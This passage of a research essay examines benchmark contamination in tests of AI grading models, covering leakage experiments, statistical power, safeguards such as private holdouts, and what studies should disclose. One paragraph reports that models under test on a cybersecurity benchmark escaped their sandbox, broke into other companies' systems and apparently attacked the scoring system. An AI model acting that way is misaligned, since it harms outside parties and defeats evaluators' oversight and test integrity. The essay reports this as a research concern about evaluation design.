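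Leaking a question raised accuracy on it by 25 points on average. It also raised accuracy on paraphrases the models had never seen by 19 points, so comparing original and reworded questions would have detected only 6 of the 25 points. The share of the gain that carried over to paraphrases is uncertain, with an interval from 50% to 113%, but much of the effect of contamination can clearly survive rewording. Reddy M and Karmakar's rewording tests may therefore have missed some contamination.

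In one experiment, Opoku and Banahene trained a model on multiple-choice science questions that ended with the letter of the correct option, but their test ranked the text of the options and never showed the letters. Accuracy on the leaked questions fell by 18 points. When they trained the model on the text of the correct option instead, accuracy rose by 49 points relative to the unleaked questions. An experiment on graders would need a similar check that the model can recall the planted keys. Otherwise, finding no effect might mean only that the training didn't work.

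To test a grading model, researchers would fine-tune it on the marking schemes and model answers for half the questions, then have it mark scripts on all of them. Comparing its marking on the two halves would isolate the effect of exposure. However, fine-tuning exposes a model to the material much more intensively than a few web pages do, so the result would not show how much a commercial model absorbs from those pages.

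### Conditions that most studies lack

The Thai bar study did not include a condition in which the grader receives neither the regulation nor the gold answer and has to supply the standard itself. In that condition, marks that match a published scheme's unusual point values would be a sign that the grader remembers the scheme, as with the Brazilian points table.

Researchers could also change the marking scheme without making it wrong. If the published scheme for the question about Priya gives three marks for explaining that an honest belief is enough and one for citing section 2(1), the altered scheme could give two marks for each. A script with a good explanation but no citation would then drop from three marks to two. The examiners would mark all the scripts again under the new scheme. The new weights contradict only the old scheme, whereas the false keys that Lee and colleagues used contradicted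 facts that a model could have learned anywhere. However, a grader may also have general habits about how many marks a citation should get.

The private questions help separate memory from those habits and from insensitivity to changes in the input. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept the conversation and the rubric fixed and reversed the answer so that the verdict should change. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct changed its verdict as expected in only 37.7% of pairs. A grader that weak might also ignore a change in the scheme, whether or not it remembered the old one.

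Scripts that reach a defensible conclusion different from the gold answer would be especially useful for distinguishing the effect of exposure from general progress. In German law, for instance, a sample solution may follow the courts on a point where textbook writers disagree with them. Nagl recommends that rubrics give such alternatives their own path and judge later steps against the student's earlier decision. General progress should make a grader better at marking all scripts, while memory of the gold answer could make it better at marking those that agree with that answer and worse at marking defensible alternatives.

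| Condition | Evidence for memory | Evidence against memory |
|---|---|---|
| No key or regulation in the prompt | The newer model gains more on published questions than on private ones | It gains equally on both |
| Altered marking scheme | On published questions, the newer model's marks stay closer to the old weights | Its marks follow the new weights equally on both sets |
| Defensible alternative answer, no key in the prompt | The newer model marks these answers too low, mainly on published questions | It marks them equally well on both sets |

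An equal result counts against memory only if the study was large enough to detect a difference.

### How many scripts a study needs

In the Thai study, which used 15 scripts, the 95% interval for the three models' alpha ran from 0.54 to 0.91, which implies a standard error of about 0.094. If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of scripts, it is roughly 0.37/√*n* for *n* scripts.

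The exposure effect combines four agreement figures, whose errors partly cancel because both models mark the same scripts. If the two models' errors on a set have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the exposure effect is 0.37 × √(2/*n*), where *n* is the number of scripts in each set. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% level, the standard error must be no more than the effect divided by 2.8, the multiplier that Xiao and Cheng also use.

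- With 15 scripts in each set, the smallest detectable effect is about 0.38.
- To detect the invented effect of 0.09, a study needs about 265 scripts in each set.

Even 265 scripts may be too few, because that figure is based on how precisely agreement among models was estimated. The interval for agreement among the Thai examiners was more than twice as wide, and doubling the standard error quadruples the number of scripts needed.

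Scripts on the same question are also not independent, because a grader that misremembers one key can make the same mistake on every answer to that question. Much can depend on a single question. In the Thai data that Akarajaradwong and colleagues report, the examiners' alpha was 0.78 on partnership debts, 0.55 on shareholders' resolutions and −0.34 on directors' authority, the question with the disputed answers.

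The usual correction multiplies the required number of scripts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of scripts per question and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same question. If ρ is 0.2, a study with 20 scripts per question needs about 1,270 scripts in each set. With five per question, it needs about 480, spread over 96 questions, so the 100 published and 100 private questions in the matched experiment would be just enough. Three questions could never provide more information than 15 independent scripts (3/0.2), however many students answered them.

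Subtracting a control group adds uncertainty. In simulations with 200 mathematics questions, Opoku and Banahene detected a planted ten-point advantage 96% of the time when they tested only the gap between original and reworded questions, but 5% of the time when they also required a clear difference from 60 private control questions. Their rule was deliberately strict, but a small private set would weaken any such comparison.

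Comparing only one older model with one newer model can't show how much of the result comes from variation between training runs. In the planting experiment, repeating the training changed the effect on leaked wording by 8 or 9 points for each model.

### What defeats each safeguard

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, August 2026) classifies contamination into five types according to which safeguards fail to stop it.

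- **Direct:** the training data contain the test item or its answer, even in different words.
- **Derivative:** they contain the source of the item, such as the reported case behind an exam problem.
- **Temporal:** they reveal how something turned out, such as an appeal whose result the model is supposed to predict.
- **Distributional:** the item is new but follows a pattern that is common in training.
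- **Acquired:** the model obtains the answer during the test.

Keeping a test private prevents only direct contamination. Angulo and colleagues say derivative contamination is endemic in law, because the material behind the correct answers has to be public before anyone can write the test. They accept that prior access is a problem only if it lets a model reach the score without having the claimed ability.

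| Safeguard | What it prevents | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Newly written questions | Recall of old items | Familiar patterns, source cases, and training after release |
| Delayed release of gold answers | Training on the official key before release | Solutions from tutors or candidates, and training after release |
| Private holdout | Direct exposure, if no other copy exists | Public originals, source cases and familiar patterns |
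| Paywalled mock exams | Easy collection of the full text | Paraphrases and discussions by people who paid |
| Marker strings | Accidental training by developers who filter for them | Copies without the marker, and developers who don't filter |
| Search blocking | Finding the answer online during the test | Memory, files in the test environment, and escape from it |

In July 2026, models being tested on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and broke into other companies' systems. OpenAI first reported that the models had reached an answer key, while independent investigators concluded that they were attacking the scoring system. Angulo and colleagues point out that one incident, with safety settings deliberately relaxed, cannot show how often models escape.

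Holding questions back offers limited protection if they are already public. In *Pass or Fail?*, Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis (2026) built one benchmark from entrance exams for selective Greek schools and another from Greece's national university entrance exams. They held back 64 questions from 2019 and 222 from 2026, but both sets came from exams that were already online, and a federation of private tutors had published solutions to the university exams. The 2019 questions had been available for years before the researchers held them back. The 2026 questions are safer only for models trained before the exams.

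Kyriazi and colleagues tested four models on 2026 exam questions and older public ones. At least three of the models came out before 2026, so they can't have trained on that year's exams. All four scored 8 to 15 points higher on the 2026 multiple-choice and true/false questions than on the older ones. On open questions, the scores differed by about two points at most. If exposure had inflated the public scores, the 2026 scores should have been lower, all else being equal. But the two sets weren't matched for difficulty, so an easier 2026 exam could have hidden a real exposure effect. The 2026 set also had only 68 multiple-choice and true/false questions, which gives a standard error of about five points. Kyriazi and colleagues report that the models ranked similarly on both sets, but this would also happen if all of them had gained from exposure.

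A paywall is another way to limit exposure, although any paying customer can pass the material on. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 980 questions from recent mock exams for the Chartered Financial Analyst qualification. Gemini 3.0 Pro answered 97.6% correctly at the first level, compared with 73.3% for a 2023 version of GPT-4. The researchers could not rule out that paraphrases or discussions of the questions had reached the training data. Most of the 24-point rise may well be progress, but the study had no matched set of new questions to measure how much.

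Private questions do expose crude cheating. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny model on the test sets of nine public tasks. It beat the best published score on all nine, including 99.5% against 75.7% on a set of legal tasks, but scored 0% on a tenth task it hadn't seen. A capable model that remembered some marking schemes would still do well on new questions, so the gap between its public and private scores would be much smaller and harder to interpret.

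### Secrecy and openness

Exam boards publish marking schemes mainly to be fair to human candidates, which seems more important than keeping old papers usable as AI benchmarks. It makes more sense for benchmark developers to write new questions, although this takes a lot of expert time. At the three hours per item that Nagl estimates for PLawBench, each renewal of a 200-question test would take about 600 hours.

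Openness also lets outsiders find mistakes. Readers can spot the omission in CILEX's answer on theft only because CILEX published the answer. In a private benchmark, the same omission could lower the score of every model that gave the full rule, and nobody outside would know why.

Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, object that private tests give too much power to the organisation that runs them. It decides who may take the test, which questions to replace and how to score the answers. Its choice of questions can also favour some models. They cite Humanity's Last Exam, whose organisers selected questions that five particular models had failed, which put those models at a disadvantage. If organisers kept such a rule secret, outsiders would not know that it had lowered those models' scores.

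As a compromise, Wohnig and colleagues propose replacing some of the questions in every round and publishing the retired ones. Before the test, the organisers would also publish a hash of each question and answer, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone edits the text. Later, they would reveal a random sample for others to check. Because a hash can prove only that a marking scheme stayed the same, independent examiners would still need to read the current schemes in confidence to check that they are right. Wohnig and colleagues are building a testing platform on these principles, so they have a stake in the proposal.

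A similar approach would suit tests of grading models. The organisers could publish the general grading rules immediately and the keys after each round, but keep a matched set of questions private for later comparisons. That set would gradually lose its value if they sent it to commercial models whose providers store the inputs.

### What to report

Angulo and colleagues propose a short disclosure form for every published score, on which "unknown" is a valid answer. When outside coders examined 38 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports, they found none that addressed all five types of contamination. The coders often disagreed about how to apply the categories, so specific facts may be more useful than labels. A study of a grading model should report:

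- when the questions, official keys and any unofficial solutions became public
- the exact version of each model and its training cutoff, or "unknown"
- who wrote the marking scheme, which version the graders used and how it treats alternative answers
- everything in the prompt under each condition, including one with no key or regulation
- the number of questions, scripts per question, candidates and examiners
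- how the researchers matched published and private questions, with older models' results on both
- agreement with examiners separately from agreement among models, with intervals that resample whole questions
- the smallest effect the study could have detected
- whether the models could search, and what the logs show.
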